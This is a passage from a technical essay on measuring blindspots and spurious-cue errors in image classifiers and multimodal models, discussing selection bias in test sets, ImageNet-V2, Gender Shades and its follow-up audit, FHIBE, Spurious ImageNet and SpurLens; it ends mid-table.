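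The table also shows that skipping the manual check would have raised the reported accuracy with ordinary ranking from 47% to 65%, because over half of the images didn't belong to the subgroup and the model did well on them. This kind of label noise makes a real gap look smaller.

Across all the hypotheses, the choice of method changed the overall result a good deal:

| Ranking for the targeted images | Comparison set | Correct hypotheses |
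|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Top 100 for the class name | 51% |
| Ordinary | Whole class | 37% |
| Contrastive | Whole class | 68% |

Only the comparison set differs between the 51% and 37% results. Only the ranking differs between the 37% and 68% results, except that contrastive ranking found enough images to test 160 hypotheses instead of 136. The students' sentences, the model and the threshold were the same for all three results.

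Domino ranked first, PlaneSpot second and the baseline third under all three procedures. A study that only compares methods can therefore still rank them correctly despite a good deal of retrieval bias, as long as the bias affects them all about equally. But the same bias could give an engineer the wrong answer about whether a model has a particular blindspot.

### When a matched comparison set cancels the bias

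Johnson and colleagues chose the top 100 images for their main analysis because they expected the same bias in both sets, so that subtracting one accuracy from the other would remove it. A little algebra shows when this works. Suppose ranking adds $b_T$ points to the accuracy on the targeted image set and $b_C$ points to the accuracy on the comparison set. If the true gap is $g$, then

$$\text{measured gap} = g + b_C - b_T.$$

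The bias cancels if $b_C$ and $b_T$ are equal. Comparing with the whole class makes $b_C$ zero and leaves a bias of $-b_T$. The measured gap is then too small if the retrieved images are easier than the rest of the subgroup. This is the argument for collecting both sets in the same way.

But using the same procedure for both sets doesn't guarantee the same bias. Suppose a group contains $N$ images, the model's accuracy on them is $a$, and the test uses $k$ of them. The bias is exactly

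$$b = \rho\,\sqrt{a(1-a)}\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{k}-1},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, across the group, between an image's being chosen and the model's getting it right. If the test uses the whole group, $N/k$ is 1 and there is no bias. If it uses a small part of a large group, even a weak correlation matters.

Suppose the test set has 2,000 giraffes and the comparison set uses 100 of them. A correlation of 0.09 between an image being selected and being classified correctly is enough to raise the measured accuracy from 83% to 98%, the increase seen in the study. Now suppose 45 of the giraffes stand behind trees, the model is 73% accurate on those, and the test uses 40 of them. The same selection procedure with the same correlation produces a bias of less than 1.5 points, about a tenth as large, because the test uses nearly all of the subgroup.

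The true gap in this example is 10 points. The measured gap depends on the comparison set and on how much ranking helps the subgroup:

| Comparison set | Ranking adds 15 points to the subgroup | Ranking adds nothing to the subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 giraffes (98%) | 10 | 25 |
| All giraffes (83%) | −5 | 10 |

The matched comparison set gives the right answer for a large subgroup, but for a rare one it makes an ordinary 10-point gap look like a blindspot. The problem is worse for broccoli, where any small group of pictures on which the model has its usual 58% accuracy would show a 30-point gap against the top 100. This may explain part of the baseline's success, since the share of correct hypotheses from random errors falls from 35% to 20% when subgroups are compared with the whole class.

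The correlation can also differ between the sets. A search for giraffes favors images with a clear view of a giraffe, while a search for giraffes with zebras also favors a clear view of the zebras, which may leave the giraffe small or half hidden.

The easiest safeguard is to report the gap against both comparison sets. If it exceeds the threshold against both, the verdict doesn't depend on which set is used, though a bias in the targeted images could still affect both results. A web search can't provide the whole class for comparison, but images from much further down the results for the class name are a partial substitute.

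Another option is to compare the matches with the rejects. When a search for giraffes with zebras returns giraffes without zebras, those pictures have passed through the same ranking as the matches. In the trial with five hypotheses, the averages imply an accuracy of about 82% on the rejects from ordinary ranking, 35 points above the matches. With contrastive ranking, they imply about 50%, only 20 points above the matches. However, the rejects have their own bias, because a picture without a zebra needs an especially obvious giraffe to rank highly.

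COCO could also be used to measure the bias directly for some hypotheses, because it labels both zebras and giraffes. A program can list every image that contains both animals, and comparing the model's accuracy on the full list with its accuracy on the top 40 gives $b_T$. Measuring $b_T$ for a dozen such pairs would show whether the two biases usually come close to cancelling.

### ImageNet-V2: the same photographs, 14 points apart

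Human checking can introduce a similar bias. The clearest example comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019), who rebuilt ImageNet's test set to see whether years of tuning on the old one had inflated the scores. They collected new photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals, and asked crowdworkers to pick those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it.

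From one pool of candidates, they built three test sets with different rules for choosing among the images:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-picked images of each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

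The researchers reviewed all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels. Average accuracy still varied by 14 points, depending only on how obvious the images were to people. A tester could produce a gap of that size on a model with no blindspot by accepting borderline pictures of a rare subgroup, because there are so few, while insisting on clear ones for the comparison set.

The matched set seemed to be the fair comparison, yet accuracy on it dropped by nearly 12 points. Tuning on the old test set didn't seem to be the cause, because the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, by a wider margin. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder in a way their matching had missed.

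*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the drop to the matching itself, which it compares to matching two piles of coins. Coins in one pile always land heads, and coins in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins look identical to the rigged ones on the recorded flips, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten.

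About ten workers had judged each image, so the selection frequencies were noisy too. The original test images had already passed one round of selection, while the new candidates came straight from a search and were on average less clear. So if a new image and an original image had both been picked by seven of ten workers, the new one was more likely to have got that score by chance. In a simplified model, a share $n/(n+c)$ of the matched set is distributed as intended and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. Here $n$ is the number of workers per image, and $c$ is smaller when the images differ more in clarity. If $c$ is 4, then 29% of the set is effectively unfiltered with ten workers, and 9% with forty.

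When Engstrom and colleagues had forty workers judge each image again, the average selection frequency was 85% for the original images and 81% for the new ones. In the first measurement, the new images' average had been slightly higher. The researchers then estimated that if the true frequencies matched, the drop in accuracy on the new images would be 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, instead of 11.7. That estimate relies on a statistical model of the true frequencies, but matching on the forty new judgements alone cut the drop to 5.7 points.

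The same problem arises when a researcher tries to repair a comparison set by matching. Suppose three people rate how clearly each tench is visible, and the researcher pairs every underwater fish with a held fish that has the same rating. Underwater fish are generally harder to see, so their high ratings are more often overestimates, and they will still be harder to see than their partners on average. Visibility will therefore account for some of the remaining gap, even though the ratings match perfectly. Scores from a second set of raters, not used in the pairing, would reveal the problem, and having more raters per picture would reduce it.

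*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the drop to the scoring. About 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, compared with about 16% of the originals. Ordinary scoring accepts only one label per image, so it marks valid answers wrong more often on the new images. Under that scoring, 315 models lost between 6 and 14 points. When any valid label counted, they lost between 0 and 11, and 78 of them lost less than one.

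This probably overstates the effect, because the labels for the two sets came from different relabelling projects. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier check of 1,000 images from each set, which found that 30% of the originals and 34% of the new images had several valid labels. Volkov and colleagues' figure for the originals, about a third, is also far above 16%. If the labels for the new images are more generous, the models get more credit on those images and the gap shrinks because of the labelling. The same annotators should label the targeted and comparison sets under the same rules, which is a practical reason to mix the two sets before labelling.

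### Choosing by caption instead of by appearance

CLIP's ranking and the crowdworkers' votes both depend on what the image looks like. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) instead selected images using only their captions. They searched the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images, for the names of ImageNet's classes. They kept an image if its caption was close enough in meaning to the dictionary definition of the class. This check separates pumas from Puma shoes, for example. The resulting dataset had 822,000 images in 915 classes.

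Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on these images than on ImageNet's own test set. In almost two-thirds of the classes, the images were also more varied than ImageNet's, and accuracy was lower where the variety was greater. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to how the images were selected. A caption such as "our giraffe trip" carries little information about the lighting, the angle or the tree in front of the animal, so selecting images by caption can't favour clear views as strongly as having a person or program look at them.

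Wrong labels could account for some of the lost accuracy, since nobody checked all 822,000 images. The researchers counter that CLIP's own accuracy differed by only about two points between the two collections. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because CLIP had helped to choose the captions. LAION's makers had also used CLIP to discard images that didn't fit their captions, so appearance had some influence on the selection of images before the search began.

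The finding suggests testing a suspected blindspot with images picked at random from all those whose captions mention the object and the setting, and checking only whether each one shows both. Appearance can still affect which images are kept, because an annotator may reject a giraffe that is hard to make out, so the labelling guide should define a barely visible giraffe as a match. The method also works only for features that people write about, such as snow or zebras. Hardly any captions mention that a giraffe is half hidden behind a tree.

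## Collecting from a complete list instead of a search: Gender Shades

Selecting by caption reduces the influence of appearance, but it still depends on which pictures people chose to post and describe. A researcher can avoid much of this dependence by starting from a complete list of people or things and using a picture of each one. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this with politicians in *Gender Shades*. They suspected that commercial programs that label a face "male" or "female" fail on darker-skinned women, and tested three such programs on the official portraits of 1,270 members of six national parliaments.

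The suspicion came from pictures other than the parliamentary portraits used in the test, so the test didn't count the original failures a second time. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Buolamwini was building an art installation that tracked people's head movements, and the tracking software worked poorly for her darker-skinned colleagues. She then submitted photographs of herself to commercial programs. Several times they found no face, and when they did find one, they consistently got her gender wrong.

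### Why a roster differs from a search

A parliament's website has a portrait of each member, however hard the face is to classify, so ranking can't favour the easy pictures as it can in a search. The dataset's coverage seems nearly complete. It has 349 faces from Sweden and 63 from Iceland, the same as the number of seats in each parliament, and 197 from Finland, whose parliament has 200 seats.

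But the list covers only members of parliament, so applying the result to other people reintroduces selection bias. Politicians are older than the general population and dress more formally. In the portraits they face the camera in steady light, with a neutral expression or a smile. Buolamwini and Gebru call this an optimistic sample and expect higher error rates on everyday photographs. Higher rates are plausible, but the gap between groups would not necessarily widen, because errors on lighter faces would probably rise too.

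Gender Shades chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because they all rank high for the share of women in parliament and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. This gave a balanced dataset with a clear contrast in skin colour, but it left out the parliaments of Asia and the Americas.

The same approach works for other objects that somebody has already listed, though not for tench, which have no such list. To test a classifier on stop signs partly covered by snow, a researcher could draw 200 stop signs at random from a city's inventory and photograph each one after a snowfall. The sample would include signs that nobody would otherwise photograph and post online.

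### Who was misclassified

Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each face for gender and skin type, and a dermatologist gave the definitive skin labels. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to assess sunburn risk. It runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Types I to III counted as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", and this grouping made the result less sensitive to labels that were off by one type.

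The error rates in spring 2017, with group sizes calculated from the published percentages, were:

| Group | Faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 567 | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 703 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker | 589 | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter | 681 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
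| Darker men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The 6.0% for Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, is probably a misprint. The totals for women and for lighter faces imply 9% or 10%.)

The most quoted figure is the 34-point difference between darker women and lighter men, but those groups differ in both gender and skin type. Lighter women are the natural comparison for darker women because they have the same correct label. The error rate for darker women is higher than for lighter women by 19 points for Microsoft, about 28 for IBM and 25 to 28 for Face++. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for darker women has a 95% Wilson interval from about 16% to 26%, much narrower than forty images of tench could give. For women with the darkest skin, type VI, MIT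 News reports error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% from two of the programs, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Part of the difference between men and women may come from where each company set the cutoff between "male" and "female". Face++ mislabelled 21.3% of women but 0.7% of men, as one would expect if it labelled unclear faces "male". With a different cutoff, it would have mislabelled fewer women and more men. The cutoff alone can't explain the errors of IBM's program, which also mislabelled 12.0% of darker men and almost no lighter men.

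### Was it the photographs?

Nearly all the lighter faces came from Europe and nearly all the darker ones from Africa, and the European portraits tended to be sharper, with less variation in pose. A program that simply did worse on poor photographs would therefore have appeared to do worse on darker skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with South Africa, whose parliament had good, consistent portraits and a substantial number of members of both skin groups:

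| South African members | Faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 154 | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
| Darker men | 192 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Lighter women | 27 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lighter men | 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The gap didn't shrink within a single parliament, as it should have if poor photographs had caused the errors on darker women. The sample from that parliament included only 27 lighter women, so their true error rate could be as high as 12%, but the lowest interval for darker women, Microsoft's, starts at about 18%.

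The men's figures are less reassuring. Microsoft's classifier made no errors on the 192 darker men from South Africa, so all of its roughly 19 errors on darker men came from the other 126, an error rate of about 15%. Most of those men sat in the parliaments of Senegal and Rwanda, whose photos varied more in pose and lighting. The Senegalese members also had the darkest skin on average, so the figures can't separate the effect of skin color from that of pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru conclude only that image quality doesn't fully account for the differences, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

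The gap may have a cause other than skin colour itself. *Gender Shades* raises the possibility that darker skin is correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested the effect of skin type by changing only that in a picture, and found that it had very little effect on the programs' answers. So "darker-skinned women" can accurately describe a blindspot without identifying its cause, as with the confounded attributes in FOCUS.

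### The companies' replies and the second audit

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, before publication. The New York Times (2018) reported that IBM promised a new version with a nearly tenfold improvement on darker-skinned women. Ruchir Puri of IBM told MIT News that the new model used half a million images of balanced types and wasn't specifically a response to the paper. In June 2018 Microsoft announced that it had expanded its training and benchmark data and cut errors on darker-skinned people by up to 20 times.

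Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and Kairos:

| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
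| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

The improvement is also evidence that the portraits of darker women were not too poor in quality to classify, since Microsoft's classifier got more than 98% of them right a year later.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement the audit caused. The companies it named improved, while Amazon and Kairos, which it hadn't named, had error rates like the named companies' old ones. This fits the idea that public naming works. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Puri also said IBM's work had been under way for eight or nine months.

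Retesting on the same faces can also overstate improvement, because a company that tunes a program until it does well on these 1,270 people may have improved it less for everyone else. The researchers hadn't given the dataset to the companies, but the paper contained enough information to rebuild it, and IBM tested its new model on a replica. A roster makes it easy to build a new test, because every election brings new members whose portraits can be used.

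IBM's own test gave an error rate of 3.46% on darker women, while the second audit measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers in which the program was at least 99% confident. As an invented example, suppose a program mislabels 46 of 271 women, or 17%. If a confidence threshold removes 100 of the women, including 40 of the 46 mislabelled, the error rate on the rest is 6 out of 171, or 3.5%. The program is no better at classifying the 100 women who were removed. A test that uses a threshold should therefore report how many people in each group get no answer.

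The audit has a milder form of the same problem because it left out faces that a program failed to detect. Detection had failed on Buolamwini's own photographs, so the published error rates may understate how often the programs fail on darker-skinned women.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the result in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, objecting that the researchers had used an outdated version of its program, Rekognition, and hadn't stated a confidence threshold. The version did change in November, after the test. The 31.4% is therefore a poor guide to the newer version, but the change doesn't make it wrong for the version customers were using in August. Amazon recommends the 99% threshold it cites for police who use face recognition, which is a different task from classifying gender.

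The difference between those tasks was Amazon's strongest point. Face recognition decides whether two pictures show the same person, and an error rate for gender is weak evidence of how often it fails. The portraits couldn't have been used to test recognition either. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) notes that studying recognition requires knowing who is in each picture, so that one can compare pairs showing the same person with pairs showing different people. With only one portrait per politician, there were no pairs showing the same person. A separate test did find serious gaps in recognition. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 recognition algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

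Amazon also ran the new version on 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The test was large enough to detect a fall from 95% to about 92% in any one group, so a 30-point gap would have been obvious. However, Amazon doesn't report the accuracies or say where the pictures came from, and it sorted people by ethnicity instead of skin type. A set of mostly lighter-skinned African Americans could miss the weakness that the parliamentary portraits had exposed.

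Metz and Singer report in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 prominent researchers then signed a letter asking Amazon to stop selling the technology to police. DevClass reports that the letter rejected several of Amazon's arguments, including the one about recognition. According to VentureBeat, the letter also criticised the program for sorting everyone into male or female. The same criticism applies to the audit's labels.

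### Labels from appearance

For *Gender Shades*, the annotators inferred gender from a politician's name, title and photograph, so strictly speaking, the error rates measure disagreement with the annotators' perception of each person's gender. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that two gender categories leave out transgender identities, and that the companies didn't say whether their programs were meant to detect gender identity or biological sex.

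Names and titles at least provide some evidence of gender besides the face. Someone who labels a stranger's photograph from the web has only the picture, as the program does. If both label a woman with short hair as a man, the test counts the program's error as a correct answer. The problem is worse when another program supplies the labels, because the test then largely measures whether two programs agree. Diversity in Faces, a collection IBM built after the audit, took its gender and age labels from classification models, according to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*

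Judging skin type from the photograph can create an accuracy gap where none exists, because an underexposed photograph makes a person look darker and is also harder to classify. This is unlikely to explain the result for the South African photographs, which have consistent lighting, but it could affect a test that uses pictures from a web search, where lighting varies.

### Consent and privacy

Members of parliament are public figures, and their portraits were available under permissive licences. Most people in web photographs haven't chosen to be public figures. IBM took the pictures for Diversity in Faces from Flickr users who had allowed others to reuse them, but a photographer's licence doesn't mean that the person in the picture has agreed to face analysis.

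The burden falls most heavily on the groups that a test is supposed to help. If a group is rare in existing datasets, an auditor has to seek out its members' faces, and the resulting collection can help others identify or track them. Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020) warn in *Saving Face* that well-meant audits can cause harm in this way.

The alternative is to ask people for pictures and pay them. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such effort for many kinds of vision model, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), built at Sony AI. FHIBE has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants submitted photographs of themselves and reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone. They can withdraw at any time and keep the money, and Sony then tries to replace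 their pictures. The researchers painted over bystanders and number plates.

Earlier collections made with consent are narrower. The Chicago Face Database and both versions of Casual Conversations mostly show people facing a camera indoors. Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs, was also made with consent, but AI wasn't a stated purpose.

### What FHIBE found

Across eight tasks, such as detecting faces and matching them, models tended to do worst on older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry, though the pattern varied considerably between models. Face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she", which Xiang and colleagues traced to greater variety in their hairstyles. CLIP often got the gender wrong for people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair. Hair may therefore be one of the correlated features behind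 the *Gender Shades* result, though nobody has shown that for the 2017 programs.

Models that detect people did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in FACET, a fairness dataset collected without its subjects' consent. The researchers found that visibility of the body mattered. In FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, accuracy didn't differ significantly by skin tone. This evidence is only suggestive, because a smaller subset also has less power to detect a difference.

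FHIBE's detailed labels divide its images into 1,234 combinations of pronoun, age group, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. Even if a model gets all nine right, its true error rate could be as high as 30%. To compare the best and worst groups, Xiang and colleagues used only groups with at least ten people and applied a Bonferroni correction. *Gender Shades* could answer one question precisely with its four large groups. FHIBE is better suited to finding hypotheses across many groups, which then need to be tested on larger samples.

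### What consent costs

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and kept just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about another $450,000. The total was about $73 per image kept, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time. A web search costs almost nothing before labelling, but at Sony's prices and rejection rate, 75 usable pictures of a single subgroup would cost about $2,200 before any fixed costs, and more if its members were hard to find.

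Payment also attracts fraud. Vendors offered more for groups that were hard to recruit, which gave people a reason to submit somebody else's photographs. The researchers removed 3,848 images they suspected were fraudulent in this way. When they searched online for 400 of the remaining people, they found 14 of them. The removed images more often showed older or lighter-skinned people, so the checks for consent changed the make-up of the sample.

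Collecting with consent doesn't remove the bias towards easy pictures either. People in FHIBE tend to stand near the camera and in the middle of the frame. FHIBE scores 70 on a standard measure of visual variety, compared with 86 and 151 for the web collections COCO and MIAP. This is probably why models did better on FHIBE than on web collections for many tasks. Accuracy measured on volunteers' photographs may therefore overestimate accuracy on street-camera pictures, even when every label is right.

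## Separating the object from its surroundings: Spurious ImageNet and SpurLens

Objects and their surroundings often vary together, as hairstyle and skin type may have done in the *Gender Shades* portraits. To learn whether a model recognises a fire hydrant or the street around it, a researcher needs photographs that show one without the other.

### Hydrants and roads

That takes four kinds of image:

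| | Road | No road |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrant | hydrant on a street | hydrant in a warehouse |
| No hydrant | street without a hydrant | living room |

The example comes from Hosseini and colleagues, whose SpurLens search gave four different top-ranked cues for tench. Llama 3.2, a multimodal model, recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual settings. When there was no hydrant, it was seven times as likely to hallucinate one (report it as present) in a street scene as in a random picture.

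The top row of the table gives an ordinary performance gap, here 13 points. It has the same weakness as the tench test, since a hydrant in a warehouse may also be badly lit or far away. The bottom row avoids this problem because its images contain no hydrant whose size or lighting could affect the result. If the model reports more hydrants in the street images than in the living rooms, and the street images really contain none, something about the streets is influencing it. The living rooms are needed for comparison because some models answer "yes" too often whatever the picture shows. When Hosseini and colleagues showed models a completely black image, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2-VL still reported the object 4% to 7% of the time.

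A model can do well in one row and badly in the other. For example, a classifier may recognize hummingbirds but also use bird feeders as evidence of them. Its accuracy on hummingbird images is then high with or without a feeder. The fault appears only on images of feeders without hummingbirds, and an ordinary test set has hardly any of those.

### Finding feeders without hummingbirds

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for such faults across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They started from the inside of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the pixels. The network computes 2,048 features of an image, multiplies each by a weight for the class and adds them up to get the class score. The researchers applied principal component analysis to the weighted features of each class's training images, which finds the combinations that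 vary most from image to image. The score for class *k* can then be written as

$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x),$$

where $c_k$ is a constant and $\alpha_l(x)$ is what component *l* adds to the score of image *x*. One of the hummingbird components responded to feeders, which are fully visible in 15% of the training images for that class and partly visible in another 15%.

To find out what a component responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it, within a limit, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. For the feeder component, the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird. A person reviewed ten components per class, using these generated images, the training images that activated each component most, and heat maps. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the choices, 322 spurious cues in 233 classes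 remained.

The researchers then looked for real photographs of the cue alone. They sorted the nine million images of OpenImages, a public collection, by $\alpha_l$ and kept those that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the class. Two people reviewed the top-ranked images and accepted an image only if both agreed that it showed the cue and not the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 images for each of 100 classes.

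Neuhaus and colleagues scored classifiers on it by AUC, which here measures how reliably test photographs of a hummingbird get a higher "hummingbird" probability than photographs of the cue alone. A classifier that ignores the cue should score close to 1. Some of the averages over the 100 classes were:

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The ResNet-50 used in the search | 57.4% | 0.630 |
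| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA-G, first trained on a larger collection | 89.8% | 0.919 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, including some of the cues. A model trained with a separate "bird feeder" class should be less likely to label a feeder as a hummingbird.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still mislabel many images, because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. For "quill", where the cue is handwritten text, the better ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 but labelled 71% or 76% of the pictures without a quill as "quill" (the paper gives both figures). It was slightly more confident when a quill was present, which is enough for a good AUC. For ice hockey pucks, the AUC was 0.69 and every picture without a visible puck was labelled "puck". The share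 of wrong labels is therefore more useful than AUC to anyone who has to act on the classifier's answers.

### Images chosen because a model got them wrong

The selection process skews that share, because every picture in Spurious ImageNet had to mislead at least two of the four classifiers used to choose it. The average error rate of those four on the dataset can't be lower than 50%. Suppose OpenImages had 10,000 photographs of empty feeders and only 200 of them misled at least two classifiers. The true rate would be 2%, but the researchers could still fill their quota of 75.

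The dataset does prove that the errors exist. If two people see no hummingbird in a photograph and a classifier labels it "hummingbird", the classifier is wrong, however the photograph was found. Researchers can also use the dataset, with some caution, to compare classifiers that weren't used to select the images. Relatives of the four that were used will probably share their mistakes and look worse than they should. The robust ResNet-50 used in the selection scored 0.630, and a separately trained one that wasn't used scored almost the same, 0.651. So the first network's low score isn't merely a result of selecting images it got wrong.

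Estimating how often a cue misleads a model requires pictures of the cue collected without consulting any model. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten such pictures each of hummingbird feeders, canals or buildings without gondolas, and US flags without flagpoles. The ResNet-50 mislabeled six, eight and seven of them, respectively. Six errors in ten images are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, and the test used three of the paper's showcase examples and its weakest classifier. But the errors clearly don't depend on the filter.

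When the researchers altered the network so that the components they had identified as spurious could no longer raise the class score, the number of wrong labels on the same 30 photographs fell from 21 to 7. The photographs had not changed, so these components must have caused most of the errors.

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) extended the search to multimodal models. For dams, for example, it kept a web image if the model under test answered "yes" to "Can you see a dam in this image?" while an object detector found no dam. Across 380 kinds of object and three models, it collected more than 950,000 images. Every image was selected because it misled the model under test, so the informative figure is how often the same images mislead other models. On average, they misled one older model built on CLIP 60% of the time, the largest Qwen2-VL 18% of the time and Llama 3.2 11% of the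 time.

The lowest of these rates may be mostly label noise. When people checked 3,800 of the images found for PaliGemma, one of the three target models, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. Llama 3.2 answered "yes" to 10% of the images from that search. Llama recognises about 80% of objects that are present, so about 4 of those 10 percentage points could be correct answers, and the ambiguous images could account for more.

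### How SpurLens ranks images

SpurLens chooses images without using the model's answers. It starts with photographs that all contain the object, such as a hydrant, and prompts GPT-4 to list 32 things that often appear with it. It then uses further GPT-4 prompts to remove candidates that are part of the object, that a detector couldn't locate (such as sunlight), or that almost never occur apart from the object. An object detector, OWLv2, scores every photograph for each remaining candidate. As in the tench results, each gap is the difference in accuracy between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images, with 50 of each for ImageNet and 100 of each for COCO. The model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about each picture, and its accuracy is averaged over the three.

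For hallucinations, the procedure is the same, except that none of the photographs contains the object. The averages over COCO's classes were:

| Model | Recognised, with cue | Recognised, without cue | Hallucinated, with cue | Hallucinated, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
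| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

These rows don't quite follow the four-way design, because SpurLens picks the cue for recognition and the cue for hallucination separately. For GPT-4o-mini and bicycles, for example, it picked water bottles for recognition and sidewalks for hallucination. The evidence is stronger when it picks the same cue for both. For GPT-4o-mini and hydrants, it picked storm drains both times, with a gap of 21.3 points in recognition and 9.3 in hallucination.

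On ImageNet, GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, which Hosseini and colleagues describe as a 26-fold increase. This ratio is the largest of the five models because the starting rate is so close to zero, but the increase in percentage points is the smallest. The 5.2% rate matters more than the ratio to someone deciding whether to use the model.

The ranking depends on the detector's accuracy. Hosseini and colleagues had people check the ten highest and ten lowest images for each of 20 COCO classes and 25 ImageNet classes. They agreed with the detector 93% of the time for COCO and 90% for ImageNet. Agreement was lower at the top of the ranking than at the bottom. For COCO, 11% of the top images lacked the cue and 4% of the bottom images had it. If those mistakes are unrelated to how hard the pictures are, they shrink a true gap of 20 points to 0.85 × 20 = 17. The actual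 shrinkage is probably greater, because the gaps are calculated from 100 images at each end and the detector is most confident about the first ten.

The researchers also recalculated the gaps for 20 object-cue pairs using human labels instead of the detector's. The two sets of gaps had a correlation of 0.988, which is good evidence that the detector finds the cues. It doesn't show that the gaps would recur on other photographs, because both calculations used the same images and the same model answers.

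### Picking the largest gap

SpurLens selects no images by the model's answers, but it does select the cue that way. As noted for tench, the largest of 32 independent gaps would average about 12 points by luck alone if the model were 90% accurate whatever the cue. That figure comes from the spread of a single gap, which with 50 images on each side has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{50}} = 0.06,$$

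or 6 points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 images on each side, the largest gap would average about 9 points instead of 12.

This overstates the luck in SpurLens, because the filters leave fewer than 32 candidates and those overlap. Roads, kerbs and storm drains appear in the same photographs, so their top 100 images include many of the same ones and their gaps rise and fall together. If the candidates for a class were equivalent to only eight independent ones, the average winning gap with 50 images per side would drop to 8.5 points.

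Hosseini and colleagues estimated the effect directly. For each class and model, they put the images in random order 16 times, calculated the gap for each order and kept the largest. They repeated this 16 times and averaged the results. The table gives the SpurLens gap first and the random-order gap second, in points. HardImageNet is a set of 15 ImageNet classes with especially strong cues.

| Model | COCO | ImageNet | HardImageNet |
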